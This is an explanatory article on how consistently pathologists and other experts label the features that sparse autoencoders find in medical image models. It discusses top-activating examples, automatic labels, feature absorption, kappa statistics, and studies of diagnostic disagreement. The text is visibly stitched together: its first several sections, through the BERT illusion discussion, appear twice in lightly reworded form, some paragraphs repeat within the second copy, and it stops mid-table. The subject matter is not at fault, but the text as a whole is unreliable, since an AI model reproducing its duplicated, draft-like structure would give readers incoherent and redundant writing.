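# How reliable domain experts are at labelling what a model's features mean

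## What a feature label is and how agreement between labellers is measured

A feature label is a short description of what makes a feature, one internal part of an AI model, become active. Researchers who study models built for specialised work, such as reading tissue slides or scans, usually lack the training to recognise the patterns themselves, so they ask pathologists, radiologists or other experts to write the labels. Audits depend on these labels. To check whether a cancer classifier relies on tumour cells or on folds in the tissue, an auditor has to know which features respond to each. Medical experts disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, even on much more familiar material. Researchers have measured that disagreement for decades, and the same measurements apply to feature labels, with some complications.

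Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, gave two board-certified pathologists sets of small square images, or patches, cut from stained tissue slides. Each patch shows tissue 128 micrometres across. The patches in a set may come from different patients and different cancers, but one feature inside a model responded to them more strongly than to the rest of a large test collection. The feature label is the phrase a pathologist writes to describe the dominant pattern in the set, using the field's standard vocabulary, such as "dense lymphocytes" (a crowd of small round immune cells) or "glandular structures".

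### Where the features come from

The model in this case, Virchow2, is a foundation model, a network that learned from a very large number of tissue images without being told any diagnoses, and whose output other programs use to detect tumours or predict survival. It turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. A single number tends to rise for several unrelated things rather than for just one, such as lymphocytes or mucus. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, but reading off one direction then also picks up some of the signal from its neighbours.

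A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network trained to undo this mixing. Kim and colleagues' version multiplies the 1,280 numbers by a matrix to get 40,960 new numbers, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Another matrix then rebuilds the original 1,280 numbers from those 30. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists. Each of the 40,960 positions is a feature, and fewer than one in a thousand of them is active on any one patch. The rebuilt lists still capture over 80% of the variance in the originals.

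Because the network is limited to 30 features per patch, it reconstructs patches better when those features match patterns that recur in tissue, and pathologists have names for many of these patterns. A feature is monosemantic when all the inputs that activate it share one recognisable meaning. The training objective rewards good reconstruction from few active features but does not require each feature to have one meaning, so a person has to look at a feature's activating inputs to find out whether it does.

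### What the labeller sees

Labellers nearly always start by looking at a feature's top-activating examples. To find these, researchers run the SAE over a collection of inputs and sort the inputs by how active the feature is on each. They then show the labeller the top of the list, commonly ten inputs. *SCALE* (2026), a method for generating altered versions of cancer slides, represents each feature by its ten highest-activating tiles.

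In Kim and colleagues' SAE, about 10,000 features are active on more than one patch in a thousand. Their test collection holds some 15 million patches, so each of these features is active on more than roughly 15,000 of them. A labeller with ten examples has seen less than a thousandth of these cases, and only those where the feature is most strongly active. The feature may do something rather different at ordinary strength. Kim and colleagues think such examples are often insufficient in pathology, where important differences can be subtle, so they added a second step. An image generator produced a series of patches in which one feature grew stronger while the others stayed fixed, and the pathologists watched what changed.

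At two minutes each, labelling 10,000 features would take one pathologist more than 300 hours. Automatic labels, which a language or vision-language model writes in the expert's place, are attractive mainly because they save this time. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used them for CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. From the 20 top-activating images of a feature, they picked the five that looked least alike, gave them to the vision-language model MedGemma with facts such as the type of scan and the anatomy it covers, and asked for a description. In a separate call, they gave MedGemma the same images and five descriptions, four of them written for other features, and asked it to pick the right one. It picked correctly for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, where guessing would give 20.

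Those scores are good, but the test was fairly easy. The 100 features were the ones that looked most monosemantic, the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, and the judge saw the same images that the description was based on. A description can be picked over the wrong ones in this test and still not fit a new scan. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step.

Labelling can also start from the names instead of the features. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, used prostate samples on which three pathologists had each outlined growth patterns such as cribriform glands (glands with a sieve-like look). For each pattern, they trained a small layer to predict what share of the pathologists had marked it at each spot, with a penalty for using many features. Each feature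 the layer kept got the pattern's name. Of 2,048 features, 69 got at least one of six names.

An advantage of this method is that no one has to guess a feature's meaning from ten pictures. But when the outlines of two structures overlap, a feature can be named after both. Most of the features named after comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour nest) are also named after cords, because the pathologists tended to draw the two in the same places. The method also can only find structures that someone outlined beforehand, so 1,979 features remain unnamed.

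### Four different questions

"What does this feature mean?" can be read as at least four questions, and an expert may be good at answering one and poor at answering another.

- Do these examples share one meaning?
- What is that meaning?
- Is the named thing present in this new input?
- Will the feature be active on this new input?

Two people can agree that a set of patches belongs together and then describe it differently. *Histoscope* asked two pathologists only whether the examples for sparse features shared one meaning, which is a step before labelling. Wesp and colleagues replaced that judgment with a calculation. They compared the lists of organs visible in a feature's ten top images, averaged the overlap over all pairs, and multiplied the result by a measure of how far the images concentrate on few organs. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it equates meaning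 with anatomy. A feature for a scanner artefact that appears all over the body would score low despite having one clear meaning.

Deciding whether a named thing is present in a new image is ordinary diagnostic work and does not involve the model. This is the question on which researchers have long measured disagreement between experts.

Predicting activity does involve the model, and it differs from judging presence because a feature can be inactive on inputs that contain what it stands for. Shi and colleagues describe this failure, which is called absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for glands and another for cribriform glands. Every cribriform gland is a gland, so both features should be active on it. But training penalises activity, and the SAE can reduce the penalty by letting the cribriform feature carry the "gland" information as well. In the simplest case, both features have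 strength 1, so the penalty on a cribriform gland falls from 2 to 1 while the reconstruction stays as good. The gland feature is then active on all glands except cribriform ones.

Its top-activating examples would not reveal this, since they would all show glands. A pathologist who writes "glands" has described the examples correctly and can easily recognise glands in new tissue, but will still be wrong about the feature whenever a cribriform gland appears. Shi and colleagues report a case from a language model in which a feature for words beginning with S does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature activates instead. In the wider tests they review, average absorption rates reach about 0.35. Those tests cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds set by hand, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for tissue. But absorption requires only a general pattern, a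 more specific pattern within it and a penalty on activity, and pathology has many such nested categories.

The activity question is very useful because we can check the answer against recorded activations, such as the value of feature 12,407 on a given patch. Deciding whether that patch contains poorly formed glands may depend on more pathologists' opinions.

A correct label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did when they switched off the named features and the corresponding grade predictions dropped by 49% to 98%.

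### Agreeing on a wrong label

Reliability is how closely labels agree, either between experts or when the same expert labels a feature again later. Validity is how accurately a label describes when the feature is active. If two experts give the same feature incompatible labels, at least one of the labels is wrong. Agreement does not show that a label is valid, because experts can agree on a wrong label.

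Suppose a feature responds to crowds of small dark nuclei, whatever the cell type. Lymph node tissue has the densest crowds, so all ten top-activating patches come from lymph nodes. Two pathologists independently write "lymphocytes", so they agree perfectly, and a third would probably write the same. But the feature also activates, a little less strongly, on small-cell lung cancer, whose cells are also small, dark and crowded. An auditor who trusts the label will conclude that a tumour classifier is detecting the immune response when it is detecting the tumour.

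In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single units of BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences that most activated each one. For unit 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels had characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A labeller who saw only one of these sets would have given the unit a confident label. Across four collections of text, the average unit showed 2.5 different patterns.

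Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a control that more labelling studies could use. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a real unit, a random direction in the model's activity, or a random draw of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern, though not necessarily the same one, in 80% of the sets from real units, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the random draws. So they were responding to something in the sentences, but it had little to do with whether the direction was one of the model's own units. The researchers attribute much of the effect to how the model arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near each other, so those at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another.

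BERT is an old model, and these were raw units rather than SAE features, which researchers train to be easier to interpret. I expect good SAE features to do better, but confirming this may be difficult. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

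## What a feature label is and how agreement between labellers is measured

A feature label is a short description of what makes a feature, one internal part of an AI model, become active. Researchers who study models built for specialised work, such as reading tissue slides or scans, usually cannot write these labels on their own because interpreting the patterns takes expert training. So they ask pathologists, radiologists or other experts. Audits then rely on these labels. For example, an auditor checking whether a cancer classifier relies on tumour cells or on folds in the tissue has to know which features respond to each. Medical experts disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, even about things far more familiar to them than a model's features. Researchers have measured this disagreement for decades, and the same measurements apply to feature labels,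 with some complications.

In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) gave two board-certified pathologists sets of small square images, or patches, from stained tissue slides. Each patch shows tissue 128 micrometres (about 0.13 mm) across. The patches in a set may come from different patients and different cancers, but one feature inside a model responded to them more strongly than to the rest of a large test collection. The pathologist looks for the dominant pattern in the set and describes it in the field's standard vocabulary. This description is the feature label, such as "dense lymphocytes" (a crowd of small round immune cells) or "glandular structures".

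### Where the features come from

The model in this case, Virchow2, is a foundation model, a network that learned from a very large number of tissue images without diagnoses attached. Other programs use its output to detect tumours or predict survival. It turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. A single number tends to rise for several unrelated things, rather than only for lymphocytes or only for mucus. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions, but reading one direction then also picks up some of the features that overlap with it.

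A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network trained to undo this mixing. Kim and colleagues' version multiplies the 1,280 numbers by a matrix to get 40,960 new numbers, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Another matrix then estimates the original 1,280 numbers from those 30. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between the original and estimated lists. Each of the 40,960 positions is a feature, and fewer than one in a thousand are active on any one patch. The estimated lists capture over 80% of the variance in the originals.

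Because the network can use at most 30 features per patch, it helps to have features that match patterns which recur in tissue, and the two pathologists reported that they recognised such patterns. A feature is monosemantic when all the inputs that activate it share one recognisable meaning. The network is trained only to reconstruct its input well from few active features, which doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning, so a person has to check by looking at the inputs that activate it.

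### What the labeller sees

Labellers nearly always start by looking at a feature's top-activating examples. Researchers run the SAE over many inputs, sort them by how active the feature is on each, and show the labeller the top of the list, often the first ten. *SCALE* (2026), a method for explaining models that analyse cancer slides, represents each feature by its ten highest-activating tiles.

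In Kim and colleagues' SAE, about 10,000 features are active on more than one patch in a thousand. Their test collection holds some 15 million patches, so a feature just above that threshold is active on roughly 15,000. A labeller with ten examples has seen less than a thousandth of these patches, all among those where the feature is most active, and it may do something rather different at ordinary strength. Kim and colleagues consider such examples often insufficient in pathology, where important differences can be subtle. They added a second step in which an image generator produced a series of patches with one feature growing stronger while the others stayed fixed, and the pathologists watched what changed.

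Labelling 10,000 features at two minutes each would take one pathologist more than 300 hours. Automatic labels, which a language or vision-language model writes in the expert's place, are attractive mainly because they save this time. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, generated such labels for CT and MRI images. From the 20 top-activating images of each feature, they picked the five that looked least alike, gave them to the vision-language model MedGemma with facts such as the type of scan and the anatomy it covers, and asked for a description. In a separate call, they gave the same model the same images with five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features, and asked it to pick the right one. It did so for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with the 20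 expected from guessing.

Those scores are good, but the test was fairly easy. The 100 features were the ones that looked most monosemantic, the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, and the judge saw the same images that the description was based on. A description can pass this test and still fail on a new scan. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step.

Labelling can also start from the names instead of the features. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, used prostate samples on which three pathologists had each outlined growth patterns such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. For each pattern, the researchers trained a small layer to predict what share of the pathologists had marked it at each spot, with a penalty for using many features. They then gave the pattern's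 name to every feature the layer kept. Of 2,048 features, 69 received one or more of six names.

An advantage of this method is that no one has to guess a feature's meaning from ten pictures. But it doesn't separate patterns that occur together in the pathologists' outlines, so most of the features named comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour nest) are also named cords. It also can only find patterns that someone outlined beforehand, which leaves 1,979 features unnamed.

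### Four different questions

"What does this feature mean?" can mean at least four different questions, and an expert may be good at answering one but poor at answering another.

- Do these examples share one meaning?
- What is that meaning?
- Is the named thing present in this new input?
- Will the feature be active on this new input?

Two people can agree that a set of patches belongs together and still describe it differently. *Histoscope* asked two pathologists whether examples shared one meaning, so it measured a judgment that comes before labelling. Wesp and colleagues replaced that judgment with a calculation. They compared the lists of organs visible in a feature's ten top images, averaged the overlap over all pairs, and multiplied the result by a measure of how concentrated the images were on a few organs. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it equates meaning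 with anatomy. A feature for a scanner artefact that appears all over the body would score badly even though it has one clear meaning.

Judging whether a named thing is present in a new image is ordinary diagnostic work. This is the question on which researchers have long measured disagreement, and it does not involve the model.

Predicting whether a feature is active involves the model, and it differs from judging whether the thing the feature stands for is present. Shi and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a feature is inactive on some inputs that contain the thing it stands for. Suppose an SAE has one feature for glands and another for cribriform glands. Every cribriform gland is a gland, so both features should be active on it. But many SAEs are trained with a penalty on activity, and the network can reduce that penalty by letting the cribriform feature carry the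 "gland" information as well. In the simplest version of the argument, both features have strength 1, so the penalty on a cribriform gland falls from 2 to 1 while the reconstruction stays exactly as good. The gland feature is then active on all glands except cribriform ones.

Suppose a feature fires on glands but not on cribriform glands, because a more specific feature fires on those instead. Its top-activating examples would all show glands, so they would not reveal the exception. A pathologist who labels the feature "glands" has described the examples correctly and can spot glands in new tissue, but will wrongly expect the feature to fire on cribriform glands. Shi and colleagues report a case of this problem, called feature absorption, in a language model: a feature for words beginning with S does not fire on "short" because a more specific feature has taken over. In the wider tests they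 review, average absorption rates reach about 0.35. Those tests cover only first-letter spelling and depend on hand-set thresholds, so the figure should not be applied to tissue. But pathology has many similarly nested categories, so the same problem could occur there.

Whether a feature was active on a patch can be checked against the recorded activation value, whereas whether the patch truly contains poorly formed glands may depend on more pathologists' opinions.

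Labellers can't tell from examples whether the model uses a feature. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the feature and measure the effect. When Zafeiriou and colleagues switched off the named features, predictions of the corresponding cancer patterns dropped by 49% to 98%.

### Agreeing on a wrong label

Reliability is how closely labels agree, either between experts or when the same expert labels a feature again. Validity is how accurately a label describes when the feature is active. If two experts give one feature incompatible labels, at least one label is wrong, so poor reliability limits how valid the labels can be. Experts can also agree on a wrong label, so good reliability does not guarantee validity.

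Suppose a feature responds to crowds of small dark nuclei, regardless of cell type. Lymph node tissue has the densest crowds, so all ten top-activating patches come from lymph nodes. Two pathologists independently write "lymphocytes". They agree perfectly, and a third would probably agree too. But the feature also activates, a little less strongly, on small-cell lung cancer, whose cells are also small, dark and crowded. An auditor who trusts the label will wrongly conclude that a tumour classifier that uses this feature is detecting the immune response rather than the tumour.

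In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single units of BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences that most activated each one. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these three sets would have labelled the unit confidently. Across four collections of text, the average unit showed 2.5 different patterns.

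As a control that more labelling studies could use, Bolukbasi and colleagues also had two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. The sentences were either the top-activating ones for a real unit, the top-activating ones for a random direction in the model's activity, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern, though not necessarily the same one, in 80% of the sets from real units, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the random draws. So they were responding to something in the sentences, but it had little to do with whether the direction was one of the model's own units. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the model placing similar sentences near each other, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another.

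BERT is an old model, and these were raw units rather than SAE features, which researchers train to be easier to interpret. Good SAE features may well do better, but it is less clear how anyone would know. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Cohen's kappa

Plain percentage agreement is the obvious measure of reliability, and it flatters. Two pathologists who call nearly everything benign will agree nearly always, even if neither looks at the slides. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

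kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose pathologists A and B each look at 100 patches and note whether cribriform glands are present:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: absent | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two pathologists agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 patches, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each answered "present" and "absent" at the same overall rates but without regard to the patch. A says "present" 60% of the time and B 50%, so both would say "present" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of patches and "absent" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the pathologists achieved 60%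 of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Whether a kappa of 0.60 is good depends on the use. Many papers use named bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. If B changed one answer in the table from "absent" to "present" on a patch where A had said "present", kappa would rise to 0.62 and move from the moderate band to the substantial one.

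The bands can also hide heavy disagreement about one category, because a single kappa covers all of them. In *Deep neural networks for automated classification of colorectal polyps on histopathology slides* (2019), five pathologists reached an average kappa of 0.72 on slides from one hospital and 0.67 on slides from others, both in the "substantial" band. Yet on the slides from other hospitals, the local pathologists had classified 46% of the tubular adenomas, a common type of polyp, as a type with a partly or wholly villous structure.

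Kappa requires fixed categories, which free-text labels do not have. If one pathologist writes "dense lymphocytes" and another writes "chronic inflammation", somebody has to decide whether the labels match, and kappa will depend on how strictly that person judges matches. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to group equivalent descriptions by hand before counting distinct patterns.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every item. It counts how many pairs of ratings for the same item agree, and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers.

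### Why rare findings lower kappa

Kappa depends on how common the finding is, and the effect is large. Take two raters with a sensitivity of 0.9 (they report the finding in 90% of the inputs that have it) and a specificity of 0.9 (they report its absence in 90% of the inputs that lack it). Their errors are independent, so one rater's slip on an input makes the other's no more likely. Give them 1,000 inputs, first with the finding in half of them and then in 5%:

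| | Present in 500 | Present in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "present" | 410 | 50 |
| They disagree | 180 | 180 |
| Both say "absent" | 410 | 770 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

In the balanced case, 500 inputs have the finding and 500 don't. Both raters correctly report it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the first group, or 405 inputs, and both wrongly report it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the second, or 5 inputs. They therefore agree on "present" 410 times and, by symmetry, on "absent" 410 times, so their observed agreement is 820 / 1,000 = 0.82. Each rater says "present" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

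With 50 positive inputs in 1,000, both raters say "present" correctly for 40.5 inputs and wrongly for 9.5, a total of 50. Each rater says "present" 45 times correctly and 95 times wrongly, or 140 times in total. Chance agreement is now 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.0196 + 0.7396 = 0.7592. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.7592) / (1 − 0.7592) = 0.0608 / 0.2408, or about 0.25. The raters are as skilled as before and disagree as often, but their kappa has fallen from "substantial" to "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

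In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox, but the low kappa here reflects a real problem. When the finding is rare, 95 of each rater's 140 reports of "present" are false alarms, so someone who relies on those reports is worse off than in the balanced case. Kappa doesn't separate the raters' skill from the rarity of the finding, so converting it into an error rate requires knowing how common the finding was.

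A very common answer has the same effect on kappa as a very rare one. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' counts for random directions, the two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 27 of 33 sets, split on the other six, and never agreed that there was none. These counts give 82% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of −0.10, slightly worse than chance. For real units, the annotators agreed on 23 of 25 sets, and kappa is 0.70. Almost all of the difference in kappa comes from three sets in which both annotators saw no pattern.

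Most SAE features are rare in this sense. Suppose the same two raters had to identify where a feature is active, and it is active on one patch in a thousand. On randomly drawn patches, their kappa would be about 0.01. (A specificity of 0.9 is pessimistic for a distinctive pattern, but even at 0.99 kappa would only reach about 0.07.) Researchers therefore tend to show raters a much higher proportion of active patches than the tissue contains. If half the patches were active, the same raters' kappa would be 0.64, and the improvement would come entirely from the choice of patches.

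## Breast biopsies: how far trained pathologists disagree on established categories

Pathologists recognise named patterns in new tissue every day, so this should be the easiest part of labelling a feature. Breast biopsies are a good test of their reliability because the diagnostic categories are decades old and have textbook criteria, and because treatment depends on the diagnosis.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 practising pathologists in eight US states to diagnose biopsies. They sorted the answers into four categories:

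- Benign without atypia: harmless tissue, including harmless overgrowth.
- Atypia: an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that falls short of cancer but raises the risk of it.
- Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS): cancer cells that have not broken out of the milk ducts.
- Invasive carcinoma: cancer that has spread into the surrounding breast tissue.

The researchers decided how many cases of each kind to include, then drew 240 at random from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont and split them into four sets of 60. Each pathologist read one set, so every case had 27 to 30 readers. They saw one slide per case, knew the woman's age and the type of biopsy, and had no time limit, but they got no definitions of the categories. To set a reference diagnosis, three internationally known breast pathologists read all 240 cases separately, then settled their differences over four full-day meetings.

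The 115 pathologists matched the reference in 5,194 of 6,900 diagnoses, or 75.3%. They did best on invasive carcinoma (96%), followed by benign tissue (87%) and DCIS (84%). On atypia they matched it 48% of the time, diagnosing benign tissue in 35% of readings and DCIS or invasive cancer in 17%. Of the 27 pathologists who read one atypia slide, 13 chose atypia, nine benign and five DCIS.

The full table of answers gives a kappa of about 0.66 between the readers and the reference, which is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, despite the lower agreement on atypia.

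The three experts on the panel also disagreed with each other. Reading alone, they all gave the same diagnosis for 75% of the cases. Their separate readings matched the panel's eventual decision 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia, but these figures overstate their reliability because each expert helped to make the decision. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' diagnoses do. The 48% therefore measures agreement with a respected panel, and nobody knows what share of the atypia diagnoses was wrong. The choice of panel doesn't seem to explain the result, though. In 17 cases where the panel was initially divided, the participants' most common answer differed from the reference diagnosis, and using that answer instead changed the results little.

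Experience helped only modestly. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. Confidence was more informative. Pathologists matched the reference in 79% of the diagnoses they felt fairly sure of and 60% of the others, so about one confident diagnosis in five still differed from the panel's.

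### The same pathologist on a second reading

In a follow-up, 49 pathologists read the same 60 slides again at least nine months later. The table compares each pathologist's agreement with their own first reading, agreement between different pathologists on first reading, and agreement with the panel in the original study.

| | With the panel | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
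|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | 92% | 89% |

Pathologists repeat their own diagnosis of atypia only ten percentage points more often than they match a colleague's. Most of the apparent difference of opinion about atypia also appears when one pathologist reads the same slide twice. If each pathologist had a private but steady definition of atypia, they would nearly always repeat their own diagnosis and would differ mainly from colleagues.

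A labelling project that can afford only one expert could ask that person to label some features again months later, without seeing the first labels. This would reveal much of the disagreement that a second expert would show, but not mistakes that the first expert makes consistently.

### Does the test exaggerate everyday disagreement?

Many pathologists were angry about the study, or at least about the headlines. For *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* (2015), Halasey interviewed three critics, two of whom worked for diagnostics companies. They objected that the test had far too many borderline cases. They also pointed out that the study didn't let pathologists look at several slides, order special stains or ask a colleague, as they can in a clinic.

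The objection about case mix is right about the overall figure. Atypia makes up 4% to 10% of real breast biopsies but 30% of the test cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included so many to get precise estimates for the difficult categories. *Breast pathology study*, a letter in CAP Today defending the research, agrees that anyone estimating overall accuracy must first correct for how common each diagnosis is.

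The research group later corrected the case mix to match US women aged 50 to 59. This raised the share of all diagnoses that the panel would confirm from 75.3% to an estimated 92.3%, but made atypia, the weakest category, look worse. The panel would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, because there is so much benign tissue to mistake for atypia. Suppose 1,000 biopsies include 700 benign cases and 60 with atypia. At the study's error rates, readers would correctly diagnose atypia in about 29 of the 60 and wrongly diagnose it in about 68 of the 700 benign cases.

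Elmore and colleagues used one slide per case so that busy pathologists would take part, and they list this as a limitation. They also note that it isn't feasible to slip so many test cases unnoticed into someone's daily work. The study can't show how much extra slides and stains would have helped, but readers did record whether they would have wanted a second opinion. On the 4,449 diagnoses where they didn't want one, they matched the panel 82% of the time. A colleague's advice could have corrected the other 18% only if the hospital required a second reading for every case, as some do.

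One of Halasey's critics, David Dabbs of the University of Pittsburgh, argued that a pathologist who hesitates between atypia and DCIS on a small biopsy may choose atypia because the surgeon will then remove the whole area, and the larger sample will settle the question. The diagnosis is then partly a decision about what to do next. Elmore and colleagues had not told participants whether to take treatment into account, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in whether they usually did so, rather than in what they saw on the slide.

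These objections matter less for feature labels than for patients. A pathologist who labels a feature usually gets a few small images with no further slides, stains or patient history, which is closer to Elmore's test than to a clinic. The labeller also has no treatment to plan, which should remove one source of disagreement. But the labeller doesn't have the fixed list of four answers used in Elmore's test, which could add another.

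### Searching a whole slide

Pathologists make some diagnostic errors before they judge any pattern. In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of pathologists at one US hospital as they searched lymph node slides for breast cancer that had spread. In the first experiment, ten pathologists, including three residents, read the same 60 slides, 45 of which contained tumour. Eight of the ten returned for a second experiment 12 months later.

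According to unconfirmed figures for these data, the mean kappa is 0.555 between pairs of readers and 0.68 for the same reader across the two experiments. Thai and colleagues have released the readers' decisions, so anyone can recompute both values. If the figures are correct, they fit the breast biopsy results, in which readers also agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other, and both kinds of agreement were well short of perfect.

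The eye tracking shows that these errors can arise because a reader misses the relevant part of the slide. One pathologist misdiagnosed a slide without ever looking at its tumour deposit, which was 0.27 mm across. A whole slide is too large to view in detail all at once, so readers have to zoom and pan. They shouldn't miss anything this way in the patches that Kim and colleagues showed their pathologists, each about half the width of that deposit. Kappas from whole slides may therefore slightly understate agreement on patches, although patches also leave out surrounding tissue that might have helped the reader decide.

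### Finer categories

Rectal cancer can form small nodules in the fat around the bowel, separate from the main tumour. A nodule may be a lymph node that cancer has taken over, or cancer growing inside a vein or along a nerve. If its origin can't be identified, it is called a "tumour deposit". For *Interobserver variation in the classification of tumor deposits in rectal cancer* (2021), Brouwer, Lord and colleagues sent 50 such nodules to eight gastrointestinal pathologists with a median of 18 years' specialist experience.

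With all four options, average agreement was 52.2%, kappa was 0.27, and all eight pathologists agreed on only three nodules. When the researchers distinguished only between lymph nodes and everything else, agreement rose to 73.5%, kappa to 0.38, and the number of unanimous nodules to 20. Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, because two people who chose the same fine category still agree on the coarse one. Kappa doesn't have to rise, so its increase suggests that the finer distinctions were harder. Brouwer and colleagues call 0.38 moderate, but it is only "fair" on the scale they used.

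The pathologists also recorded which tissue structures they saw in each nodule. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether the nodule was round, but 0.34 on whether it had a capsule and 0.32 on whether it had a vessel wall, so they often disagreed about the evidence as well as the conclusion. They interpreted the rules differently too, as some called a nodule venous invasion only if it lay entirely within a vein, while others thought any sign of a vein ruled out a tumour deposit.

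Earlier editions of the staging rules show that a simpler definition can improve agreement. One edition counted every nodule larger than 3 mm as a tumour deposit, and a study of that rule found a kappa of 0.84. The next edition used the nodule's outline instead, and kappa fell to 0.21. A size limit is easy to apply consistently, but Brouwer and colleagues say that neither the size nor the shape criterion had a scientific basis. Teams that write feature labels face a similar choice. "Dark area" will probably get better agreement than "poorly formed glands", but it may be too vague about what activates the feature to be useful in an audit.

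### Simple structures

Pathologists agree much more often when they have to identify a distinct object. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, Bauer, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested a slide scanner by asking three pathologists to find 23 kinds of cell and tissue structure, such as cartilage cells and bone-dissolving cells, in marked regions of 69 slides. Each pathologist read every region three times, more than two weeks apart, with the region rotated differently each time. The pathologists agreed with each other 91.7% of the time and with their own earlier readings 93.5% of the time.

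These numbers are not comparable with the kappas above, because they measure raw agreement and the researchers chose slides that contained the structures. The scanner's maker also funded the study and employed several of its authors.

Two of the three readers agreed with each other 95.8% of the time, about as often as each agreed with their own earlier readings. Their disagreements therefore seem to have been occasional slips rather than real differences of opinion about what the structures look like. The third reader was less consistent, agreeing with their own readings 89.2% of the time, and lowered the overall figure. In a panel this small, one person can make the labels look less reliable than the difficulty of the task would explain.

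Readers also disagreed about structures with simple names. Fat cells, which medical students learn to recognise early, were among the most disputed. In one example, the researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken the intended fat cell for an artefact or been distracted by a more striking structure nearby. A feature labeller could easily be distracted in the same way, because the most eye-catching thing in a patch may not be what activated the feature.

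### Rare findings and hard ones

A low kappa can mean that raters really disagree, or only that the finding is rare. A study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, has examples of both. Sippl, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulated Raman Spectroscopy for Intraoperative Glioblastoma Diagnosis*, asked 12 raters, half of them residents, to look for seven findings in images of stained frozen sections from 30 tumours. The raw agreement below is not in the paper, but is calculated from the other two columns using the formula for Fleiss' kappa.

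| Finding | Readings that reported it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely packed cells | 83% | 91% | 0.69 |
| Varied cell and nucleus shapes | 80% | 77% | 0.28 |
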